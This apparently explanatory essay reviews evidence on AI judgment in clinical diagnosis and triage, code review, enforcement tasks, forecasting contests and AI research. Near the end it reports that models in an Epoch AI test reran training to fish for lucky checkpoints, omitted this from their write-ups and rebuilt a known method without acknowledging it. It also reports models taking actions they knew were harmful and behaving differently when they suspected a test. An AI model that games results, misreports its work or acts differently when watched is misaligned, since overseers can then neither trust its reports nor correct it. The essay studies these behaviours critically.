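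Three well-chosen facts were usually enough for a correct diagnosis. Ling let the model read the whole case file, without the diagnosis, and rank the most useful facts. Given only the top three, the model was right in 73.5 percent of cases. When it had to ask for facts instead, a quarter of its requests repeated something it already knew, and another 16 percent matched nothing in the file. Letting it choose from a menu of possible questions did not help. In some of the cases the model got wrong, Ling then added either the top-ranked missing fact or another fact from the same file. The top-ranked fact corrected the diagnosis 39 percentage points more often, so the missing facts caused many of the errors.

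The comparison exaggerates the loss in two ways. Ling chose cases that the model had already solved, and some of those successes were probably lucky, so scores would have fallen somewhat on a second attempt anyway. Ranking facts after seeing them is also easier than asking for them, because the model can see which test came back abnormal. No doctors attempted the same task. The main text names GPT-5.5 as the main model tested, but the appendix names DeepSeek V3.2, an older model. A smaller comparison of four models found a gap in all of them, though in one it could have been due to chance.

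### Knowing when to stop

The adviser on the phone must also decide when she knows enough to act. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) isolated this decision by giving nine models the facts of 1,050 published cases one by one. After each fact, the model could wait for the next or choose one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. Three other AI models had marked the point where the facts left only one possible diagnosis.

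Many models answered before the facts were sufficient for a diagnosis, and others kept waiting long after they were. Models still waiting when the facts became sufficient gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70 to 86 percent, so they mostly had the necessary knowledge. When Feng and colleagues made models that had answered early wait until that point, accuracy in those cases rose by 30 to 48 points. Presenting the early facts in a different order changed the outcome in 29 to 53 percent of cases, depending on the model.

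With extended reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B answered too early in 94 percent of cases, up from 37 percent without it, and its accuracy fell from 73 to 37 percent. Step-by-step reasoning had made models more robust to Bedi and colleagues' altered exam questions, so a method that helps with a prepared question can hurt when the model has to decide whether the question is ready to answer.

This test did not penalize waiting unless the model never answered, which made answering early a clear mistake. In a real emergency, waiting delays treatment, so a model that waited for certainty would do better on this benchmark but could do worse on the advice line.

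### Revising a judgment

Medical schools use script concordance questions to test whether people revise their conclusions by the right amount when new facts arrive. Test-takers read a case, then a new finding, and judge how much more or less likely it makes a diagnosis. The score measures only agreement with a panel of experts. McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, gave 750 such questions to four models. The best, GPT-4o, scored 63.6 percent, markedly below its usual results on medical exams. The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior trainees or fully qualified doctors.

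*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) compared a model's predictions with real outcomes from intensive care. The model repeatedly estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, either from the current data alone or from the current data and its own previous estimate. Including the earlier estimate made the new one less accurate in 46 percent of cases and more accurate in 30 percent. In a second experiment, the researchers invented the previous estimate. Raising it from 10 to 90 percent increased the new estimate by an average of 26 percentage points, although the patient data were the same.

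This is good evidence that an earlier answer can distort a later one, but we can't conclude much from it about the best current systems. All eight models were small, and the main one, Qwen3-8B, could barely predict which patients would need a ventilator even without the distraction, scoring 0.545 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

### When a member of the public asks

Most people who consult a chatbot about their health are not trained to describe symptoms. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what care to seek. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked.

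Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent, doing no better than the control group.

The models were the same, so their medical knowledge cannot explain the difference. Some users left out important symptoms. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the user did not include it in the final answer. Accuracy in choosing care fell by less, largely because the models had been poor at this even when given all the facts.

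The researchers also found that neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. An AI playing a patient tends to answer clearly and completely, which removes much of the difficulty. The study used models from 2024 and participants who were not actually ill, so the size of the loss may be different for newer models or for people who are ill, but measuring it would still require real people.

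### When the marking changes

Some reported failures result as much from how the answers were marked as from how the model performed. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) took 21 models through 29 published cases in stages. According to the study's press release, Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, all the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time when they had all the information, but failed to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses at the start of a case more than 80 percent of the time.

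A list counted as a failure if it missed a correct option or included an incorrect one. If a model judged each of ten options correctly 85 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would fail about 80 percent of the time. On the study's more forgiving measure, the models' overall accuracy ranged from 81 to 90 percent, and they did about 21 points worse on the early lists than on the final diagnosis. That loss is substantial, but far smaller than the headline makes it seem. Rao and colleagues had also turned off the models' optional reasoning settings.

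A dispute about emergency advice shows how hard it can be to separate an AI's judgment from the way its answers are marked. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported that OpenAI's consumer health tool rated emergencies as less urgent than they were in 52 percent of responses, telling patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. The 64 responses were to variations on only four written cases covering two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned one asthma attack. In an extra test with textbook emergencies such as strokes, the tool made no such errors in 128 responses.

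In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models the basic versions of the original cases. They varied the wording of the case and whether the model had to reply with one of four letters or could answer freely. Two AI judges converted the free answers to letters.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low | All cases rated acceptably |
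|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% | 82% |
| Original | Free text | 35% | 81% |
| As a patient might write | Letter | 21% | 84% |
| As a patient might write | Free text | 50% | 79% |

Patient-style wording alone did little to lower performance. On the emergency cases, most of the drop came from letting the model answer in its own words. These free answers often told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to an emergency department if a blood test was high or a symptom returned. The judges had to ignore the conditional advice and score the main recommendation, so they rated it as not urgent enough. Across all the cases, 60 percent of the free answers to patient-style messages depended on information the model didn't have, and 37 percent asked the patient a question.

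Asking the woman on the phone about her jaw would be good judgment, but a test that ends after one message gives no credit for it. But the letters do not prove that the free answers were safe. A frightened patient might not do the blood test. Also, because each format produced new answers, Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not tell how much the advice itself had changed. A better test would script the patient's replies and let the conversation continue.

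Newer models still underrate some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three models on questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 50 responses to high-risk questions. ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. However, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, found that a tool built for physicians leaned towards caution.

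### Consultations and clinics where AI did well

Google's AMIE is strong evidence that AI can handle more than prepared cases. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025), actors playing patients consulted either AMIE or one of 20 primary care physicians by text message, using 159 scenarios. AMIE had to ask for the facts, which it had been trained to do. It diagnosed more accurately than the physicians, and specialist physicians rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. However, the primary care physicians were not used to consulting by text, and actors are easier to interview than real patients. NEJM Journal Watch reports that AMIE also outperformed unassisted physicians at listing the correct diagnosis in more than 300 published cases, although it saw only the patient's history and they also saw test results.

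Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the records of real emergency patients. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique by allenlimd, reports that when patients first arrived, the model was right in 67 percent of cases and two experienced physicians in 50 to 55 percent. By the time patients were admitted to hospital, with full test results, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The model's lead was therefore clearest when it had the least information, whereas one would expect the opposite if missing facts hurt AI more than doctors. However, both the model and the physicians worked from notes, so hospital staff had already spoken to the patients and decided what to write down.

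*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), the largest test in working clinics, gave the AI a supporting role. It covered 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, which carried out the study with OpenAI. Clinicians whose software included an AI check on their notes made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, as judged by physicians who reviewed the records. The study did not find a clear difference in patient outcomes.

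In these successes, either the developers had trained the system to interview patients or a professional had gathered the facts. This is consistent with the poor results among the public, who had neither advantage. These successes also show that language models' difficulty with asking questions is not fixed.

### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Software offers a cleaner comparison because researchers can grade the same work by both standards. In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38 percent of the time. METR then reviewed the passing code by hand and found none of it ready to merge. Fixing each piece would have taken 26 minutes on average. The code often performed its main function but lacked documentation or adequate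 tests, or did not meet the project's style standards.

In METR's 2026 study, the four maintainers would have rejected about half of the later models' fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their verdicts. Without that adjustment, METR would have blamed the models for some of the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68 percent of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. Unlike human contributors, the agents also could not revise their work after criticism.

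Missing context explains part of the difference, and it slows people down too. *AI Can Solve Your Benchmark. Can It Fix Your Codebase?* (Russo, 2026) describes an earlier METR study in which skilled contractors unfamiliar with a project took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to resolve the same issues. One issue required simple comments in ten files. A maintainer finished in five minutes and a contractor in 93, while three AI agents (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) failed in all 30 attempts. The instructions did not specify which conventions to follow or how much detail to include. The maintainers already knew, and the contractor could eventually work it out, but the agents could not, so they failed partly because they lacked the ability.

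Newer benchmarks are designed to include the maintainer's standard in the score. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In Anthropic's comparison of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1 percent. The gap between this and the 80.9 percent that the best model had reached on SWE-bench Verified by February doesn't measure the effect of a stricter standard, because the tasks are also different. But METR's reviewers in 2025 found nothing they would merge unchanged, so unless FrontierCode's tasks are much easier, models have become considerably better at meeting standards that go beyond passing the tests.

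### Does the gap close as models improve?

METR also scored 170 tasks, most of them in software, on 16 features that make real work "messy", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works, whether mistakes are irreversible, and whether the agent has to find information that the instructions omit. Models released up to early 2025 did worse on messier tasks. Russo reports that agents that completed about half of the well-specified tasks completed fewer than a quarter of the most realistic ones. But success rates rose at about the same pace on messy and clean tasks.

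Equal progress leaves the gap between messy tasks and tidier ones unchanged. METR found a similarly steady gap between the tasks a model completes 80 percent of the time and those it completes half the time. The more reliable tasks are four to six times shorter, measured by how long they take a human expert, and both lengths doubled about every seven months. A model that completed two-hour tasks half the time could therefore complete 20- to 30-minute tasks 80 percent of the time, and on that trend its successors would reach 80 percent on two-hour tasks 14 to 18 months later. If messiness works in the same way, models would also come to succeed at messy tasks, but later than at tidier ones.

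The delay may not be fixed. METR could score most of its messy tasks automatically, so they included little of the messiest work, where people disagree about what counts as success. Its 2026 study suggested that models were improving more slowly when judged by maintainers than when judged by automatic tests, though the evidence for this trend was weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Also, once models score nearly 100 percent on a benchmark of clean tasks, any further improvement on messy tasks must narrow the gap in scores, even if models still make just as many errors that only a maintainer would notice.

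Making a task messier can improve performance. When METR gave the files in one task random names, o1's success rate rose from 34 to 50 percent. With the original names, o1 often searched for the exact phrase in its instructions and stopped when no file matched. The random names led it to search more widely. The cleaner version had encouraged a shortcut, as the familiar answer did in Bedi and colleagues' exam questions.

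### Applying rules and establishing facts

*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) compares several parts of environmental enforcement work, from citizens' complaints to penalties. Its 2,521 tasks come from real cases. The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Range among the top five models |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the type of penalty | 88.9 | 82.8–89.4 |
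| Decide the penalty | 55.9 | 50.8–67.8 |
| Plan an inspection | 86.9 | 27.8–86.9 |
| Extract evidence from documents | 97.3 | 66.5–97.3 |
| Combine several pieces of evidence | 23.6 | 23.6–49.5 |
| Detect contradictions in the evidence | 26.4 | 22.5–29.1 |

Models did well at matching settled facts to a rule, but badly at deciding whether the evidence supported the facts. In one case about agricultural wastewater, they had to consider together where an inspector took a sample, whether the treatment plant was running, and how the inspector did a rapid test.

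This is weaker evidence than METR's because the tasks differed in how they were marked as well as in structure. A program could check answers to the rule-based tasks, while an AI judge marked the open-ended ones against a list of requirements. Open-endedness also doesn't explain the whole pattern, since GPT-5.5 did very well at planning an inspection, which is an open-ended task.

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score but was the worst of the five models at combining evidence. Either this skill does not follow from general ability, or the judge rewarded something that GPT-5.5's answers lacked. An agency choosing a model to help its inspectors would do better to look at scores for that task and check some of the marking by hand than to rely on the overall ranking.

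### Knowing that an action is harmful and refraining from it

Many tests of ethical judgment ask a model to evaluate an action, but in ordinary work the model has to notice an ethical problem itself while trying to finish something else. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) compared the two situations. When asked separately about an action, a model often called it harmful, but it still took the same action during a task. Telling the model that the action would affect a real person unconnected to the task did not make it less likely to go ahead.

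The model could identify the harm, so missing knowledge can't explain this, and neither can a stricter grader. A direct question draws attention to the ethics of an action, whereas a task draws attention to its goal. As with people's maximum and typical performance, what the model can recognise when asked differs from what it does by default during a task. Similarly, Feng and colleagues' models could identify the right diagnosis when they had enough evidence, but often did not wait for that evidence.

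Newer models in the institute's tests took the harmful action less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their judgment may have improved, or they may have behaved better because they suspected a test.

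## How well do AI systems judge real events, markets and businesses?

Testing AI systems on forecasts of future events avoids two weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks, leaked answers and doubtful marking. A system cannot have memorised the result of next month's election, and its forecast can be scored against that result instead of a marker's opinion. But as in human forecasting tournaments, somebody else chooses the questions, so these tests don't measure how well a system decides which questions to ask, which is part of an adviser's job.

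### How ForecastBench compares AI with top human forecasters

The best-known test of this kind is *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks, the institute releases a new set of yes-or-no questions about the future. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated data (for example, whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 percent in a month). The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites (for example, whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030).

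In July 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered questions from a set of 200. The table gives Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. A forecaster who always predicts 50 percent scores 0.25. The human scores are for each group's median forecast.

| | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
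| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Best model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given the current market forecast for each market question. The best model without these forecasts scored 0.136 overall. For market questions that were still open, Karger and colleagues scored each forecast on its agreement with the crowd, measured by its distance from the latest market forecast.

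The gap then narrowed quickly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The best models seemed to beat the human crowd but still trailed expert forecasters. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, adjusted for question difficulty. It projected that models would catch up in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

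According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters by July 2026. The best, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute thought this significant because market questions often require judgment about one-off events.

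If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 41 percent of the time. The result is consistent with equal accuracy but does not prove it. The institute said the results fit equal accuracy better than an AI lead. It also said its comparison was becoming less reliable because it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

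### Comparing forecasts of different questions

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that AI systems which kept improving were being compared with human performance from two years earlier. The institute confirmed, in a statement quoted in Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, that the newer systems had not answered any of the same questions as the superforecasters.

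The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions. On a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80 percent chance, the market price implies 60 percent, and the event happens. The forecaster scores 0.04 and the market 0.16, so the adjusted score is −0.12. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. The comparison is fair only if the market was as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty statistically, using models that answered overlapping sets of questions.

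The published scores are also easy to misread. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, using an index from 0 to 100 where higher is better. By August they trailed Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The formula explains why:

index = 100 × (1 − √(A + C))

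A is the forecaster's adjusted score, and C is the market's average Brier score across the questions. The superforecasters' A stayed at −0.0173, but C rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions were added. The five-point fall in their index therefore does not mean they became worse forecasters.

Good Judgment also said that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although its own research shows that teams do better. But Karger and colleagues report that about halfway through the nine-day exercise, the forecasters could see and discuss one another's estimates. They still had far less time to revise than forecasters in a long tournament, so the 2024 scores may understate what superforecasters can do.

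### Were the systems copying the market?

Even when the outcome of an event isn't known yet, a forecaster can look up what other people expect. Bastani and colleagues found that when GPT-4.5 was given market forecasts, its own forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Staying this close to the market put GPT-4.5 ahead of newer models on market questions.

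Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison appears to use the market price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as the price forecasters had seen. The due-date price was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate. By Dominus's other figures, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries (75 percent) did no better than someone who copied the older price. The institute told Dominus that the newer price was the right standard because these systems could use tools to look it up.

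Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Dominus argues that neither needs the correction for multiple tests, because others had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters. But the institute had singled out Cassi's system because it topped the same leaderboard, so its score probably includes some good luck.

The institute also runs its own basic models with and without the market price. Their median score on the index was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 50, and copying the market price would have scored 70.9. An adviser facing an open-ended problem rarely has a market price to start from, so the lower score is a reason to be cautious about treating market questions as evidence of judgment. The basic models could not search for information, so their results don't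 show how well Cassi's system would do without prices.

### Contests on the same questions

Metaculus runs a more direct test, in which AI forecasting programs (bots) answer the same questions as ten professional forecasters with excellent records, without seeing the professionals' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the score of a team of the ten best bots against the professionals in each contest. A negative score means that the professionals did better.

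| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what happened divided by the professionals' probability. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. At −0.3, the difference is 0.3 percent. The p-value for the summer result (0.935) implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either team could still be modestly better. Good Judgment said in July that Metaculus's professionals led "by a large margin", but the 2026 results no longer support this.

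Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer contest, even though having 274 bots gave many more chances for one to get lucky. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so the near-tie depended on choosing good bots.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition with about 50 questions per season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished summer contest. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. Fifty questions are too few to separate forecasters of similar skill, but bots could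 hardly do this well season after season if they were still far behind the best people. The autumn contest ends on January 1, 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

### Do better models make better forecasters?

In their original study, Karger and colleagues compared models' forecasting errors with their scores on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes on which of two replies is better. The correlation was −0.68, so models that users preferred tended to forecast more accurately. Forecasting error also had a correlation of −0.67 with the computing power used in training.

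These figures resemble the correlations between ordinary benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. General ability therefore appears to predict forecasting about as well as it predicts other skills. The relationship is also much stronger than among the people in Mellers and colleagues' tournament, where scores on a reasoning test had a correlation of −0.23 with forecasting error. But the models varied widely, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas the people all had degrees and mostly reasoned well.

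The correlation of −0.68 comes from only 17 models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.30 to −0.87. The models also differed in age, which can inflate such correlations. Chatbot Arena is not a structured test, because users ask whatever they like and their questions may have no right answer. The correlation therefore does not show whether scores on mathematics or coding benchmarks predict forecasting accuracy among models of the same age.

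Metaculus provides a closer comparison by running bots that use the same instructions with different models. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored higher than the newer GPT-5.2 in the spring contest, though the difference could easily have been luck. All eight models that competed at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting did better at the higher one. More reasoning also helps models with mathematics and exam questions, so this is some evidence that the same ability helps with forecasting.

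However, the underlying model is not enough to predict which bot will win. The best bot with the standard instructions came 18th of 173, behind bots with more elaborate systems for research and for combining forecasts. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate by Metaculus that such a system improves forecasts as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Someone choosing a forecasting system would therefore learn more from its record than from its model's benchmark scores, just as an employer would learn more from a human forecaster's record than from their test scores.

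### How much of the error could anyone remove?

Regularity limits how accurate any judge can be, and the Brier score shows how the limit works. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, given everything anyone could know. A forecaster who says 70 percent will score 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. One who says 80 percent will average 0.22. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the average score is:

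(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

A better forecaster can reduce only the first part, and researchers can't measure the second directly because they don't know p. On the 57 resolved market questions in Dominus's analysis, the superforecasters scored 0.083, but that score alone doesn't show how much they could have improved. If every event had a true chance of 9 percent, a perfect forecaster would score 0.082, and the superforecasters would have almost no room to improve. If a perfect forecaster could have known nearly every outcome in advance, almost all of the superforecasters' error would be avoidable.

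Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. A 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and others offers some support. In that study, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent on American football and 6 percent on film revenues.

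Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* objects that sports leagues deliberately keep games hard to predict, for example by capping team spending on players. Knowing how good the two teams were improved predictions only a little, and using the market increased that improvement by about half. On Metaculus, professional forecasters improve on guessing by about three times as much as the markets did in football, which suggests that world events are more predictable than games.

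The same article makes three rough estimates of how much better AI could become, by analogy with earlier advances in forecasting and chess. If a prediction market gave an event a 50 percent probability and the event later happened, these estimates imply that the best possible AI would have given it a probability between 54 and 62 percent on average. By the article's own account, some of its figures are guesses, and the chess analogy is particularly weak because chess involves no chance.

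Top forecasters are not yet as accurate as they could be on at least one subject, AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated this progress over 18 months by more than AI experts did, so at least some of their error was avoidable. AI forecasters have also underestimated it. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Methods that rely on past rates of change can work well on most subjects but still fail where the rate is rising.

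### Making money from forecasts

Trading tests whether a system can find prices that are wrong, which is harder than matching them. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test of forecasts about the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its own forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. But the Federal Reserve makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year, so it is hard to tell skill from luck in this test.

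Some developers report large profits. One told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If all its bets had been fair, the chance of this would have been at most 35 in 2 million, or about 1 in 57,000. The account rests on the developer's word, but if it is accurate, luck is an unlikely explanation.

A bot can make such a profit without having better judgment on any one question. It can check hundreds of small markets every week and bet on the few with obvious mistakes, which a person might also spot but would not have time to look for. The developer said he could not repeat the result with more money because his AI had already taken the easy profits. Prediction market profits partly measure speed and diligence, which are valuable in business but will not necessarily help with a single difficult decision.

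Another developer claimed to be beating the stock market by 25 percent. Suppose 20 funds have no skill and their annual results typically differ from the market's by 20 percentage points (one standard deviation). About two of them will beat it by at least 25 points in any one year, and those two are the most likely to talk about their results. A fund with a real advantage of 5 points a year would need 64 years for its average lead to reach twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. A bettor who wins 55 percent of even-money bets would reach the same threshold after only about 400 independent bets.

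A short trading contest between AI models provides little evidence about whether benchmark scores predict trading skill. If six equally skilled models compete, the one with the best benchmark scores has a one-in-six chance of finishing first and the same chance of finishing last. Hundreds of trades may not help much if they all depend on the same rise or fall in the market. A convincing test would need to cover many separate periods and adjust returns for the risk each model took.

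### From forecasts to business decisions

Someone running a business mostly needs to know what will happen if they do one thing instead of another. Suppose a shop cuts its prices whenever trade is slow. Its records will show low prices alongside low sales, so a good forecaster who knows only that prices will be low next month should expect poor sales. But the owner wants to know whether cutting prices would raise sales, and it may. The shop's own actions shaped the cases in its records, which is the same problem that misled the recruiter whose training made his choices look good.

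There is less evidence that AI systems can answer such questions. Alexander reported in November 2026 that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs. Experts he spoke to thought AI had improved but was still behind superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast does not give the effect of an action, as the shop's records show. A real shop also cannot go back and try a different price in the same month.

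Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. A simulated business would allow the same kind of test, and researchers could run it enough times to separate good management from luck. But success in one simulation might not carry over to another, just as students who ran one simulated company well often did less well with the next.

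The owner also has to notice which questions are worth asking. Good Judgment reported in April that in its trials, leading models wrote forecasting questions that relied on nonexistent data or left it unclear what would count as a yes. The company has a commercial interest in finding these faults, and newer models may do better, but no forecasting contest would reveal this weakness because the organisers write the questions. De Neufville, who has the opposite interest, now thinks hard-to-quantify judgment matters less in forecasting than he used to think, because AI can replace much of it with research that would take a person a week. This is plausible once the owner has asked whether a price cut would raise sales, but less so if sales are falling because a regular supplier has started sending poor-quality goods and nobody has thought to ask about the supplier.

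## Does AI skill at problems with checkable answers carry over to open-ended research?

Like the shop owner, a researcher has to work out which questions are worth asking. But research also includes many tasks whose answers others can check, such as proving a theorem or making a program run faster. That makes it a good place to look for a link between solving such problems and deciding what to investigate, what the results mean and when to give up.

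### A very hard problem can be highly structured

In 2026 AI settled several famous problems in mathematics. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another undoes it by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, measures how much the map stretches space near each point. In this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

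A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check a counterexample, one calculates the map's Jacobian determinant, confirms that it is a nonzero constant, and shows that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it can't be undone. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

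The problem was very hard, but it had a precise statement and a decisive test. Of Herbert Simon's six marks of a well-structured problem, it clearly lacked only the last, a practicable amount of search. By contrast, any medical student knows enough to suspect a heart attack in the phone call about the upset stomach, but nobody has stated the problem, and people may disagree about what a good result would be.

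AI models are now very good at hard problems with clear answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the top tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. But mathematicians also decide which conjectures are worth stating, and the benchmark doesn't measure that skill.

### Inventing a training method

Machine learning researchers can't settle most of their questions with proofs, but they can run experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch AI compared the models' results with SDPO, a recent human-invented technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

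This task was only partly open-ended. The models had a score to improve and a strong existing method to beat, but they had to choose their own ideas and experiments and interpret the results. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. This fell to 15 percent after Epoch AI adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

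Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from lucky ones. If a method does nothing, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. The models' transcripts show that they knew enough statistics to recognise this problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. As in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the models could identify a fault in an action and still take it.

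Two newer models did better, but the SDPO paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments, although the published results showed it could work. Having the right idea was not enough for either model to fully match the original.

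No human team took the test under the same conditions. Epoch AI chose SDPO because it had worked, and most attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. A human team with the same computing budget might also have found nothing, though it would be expected to say so.

### Answering an unpublished research question

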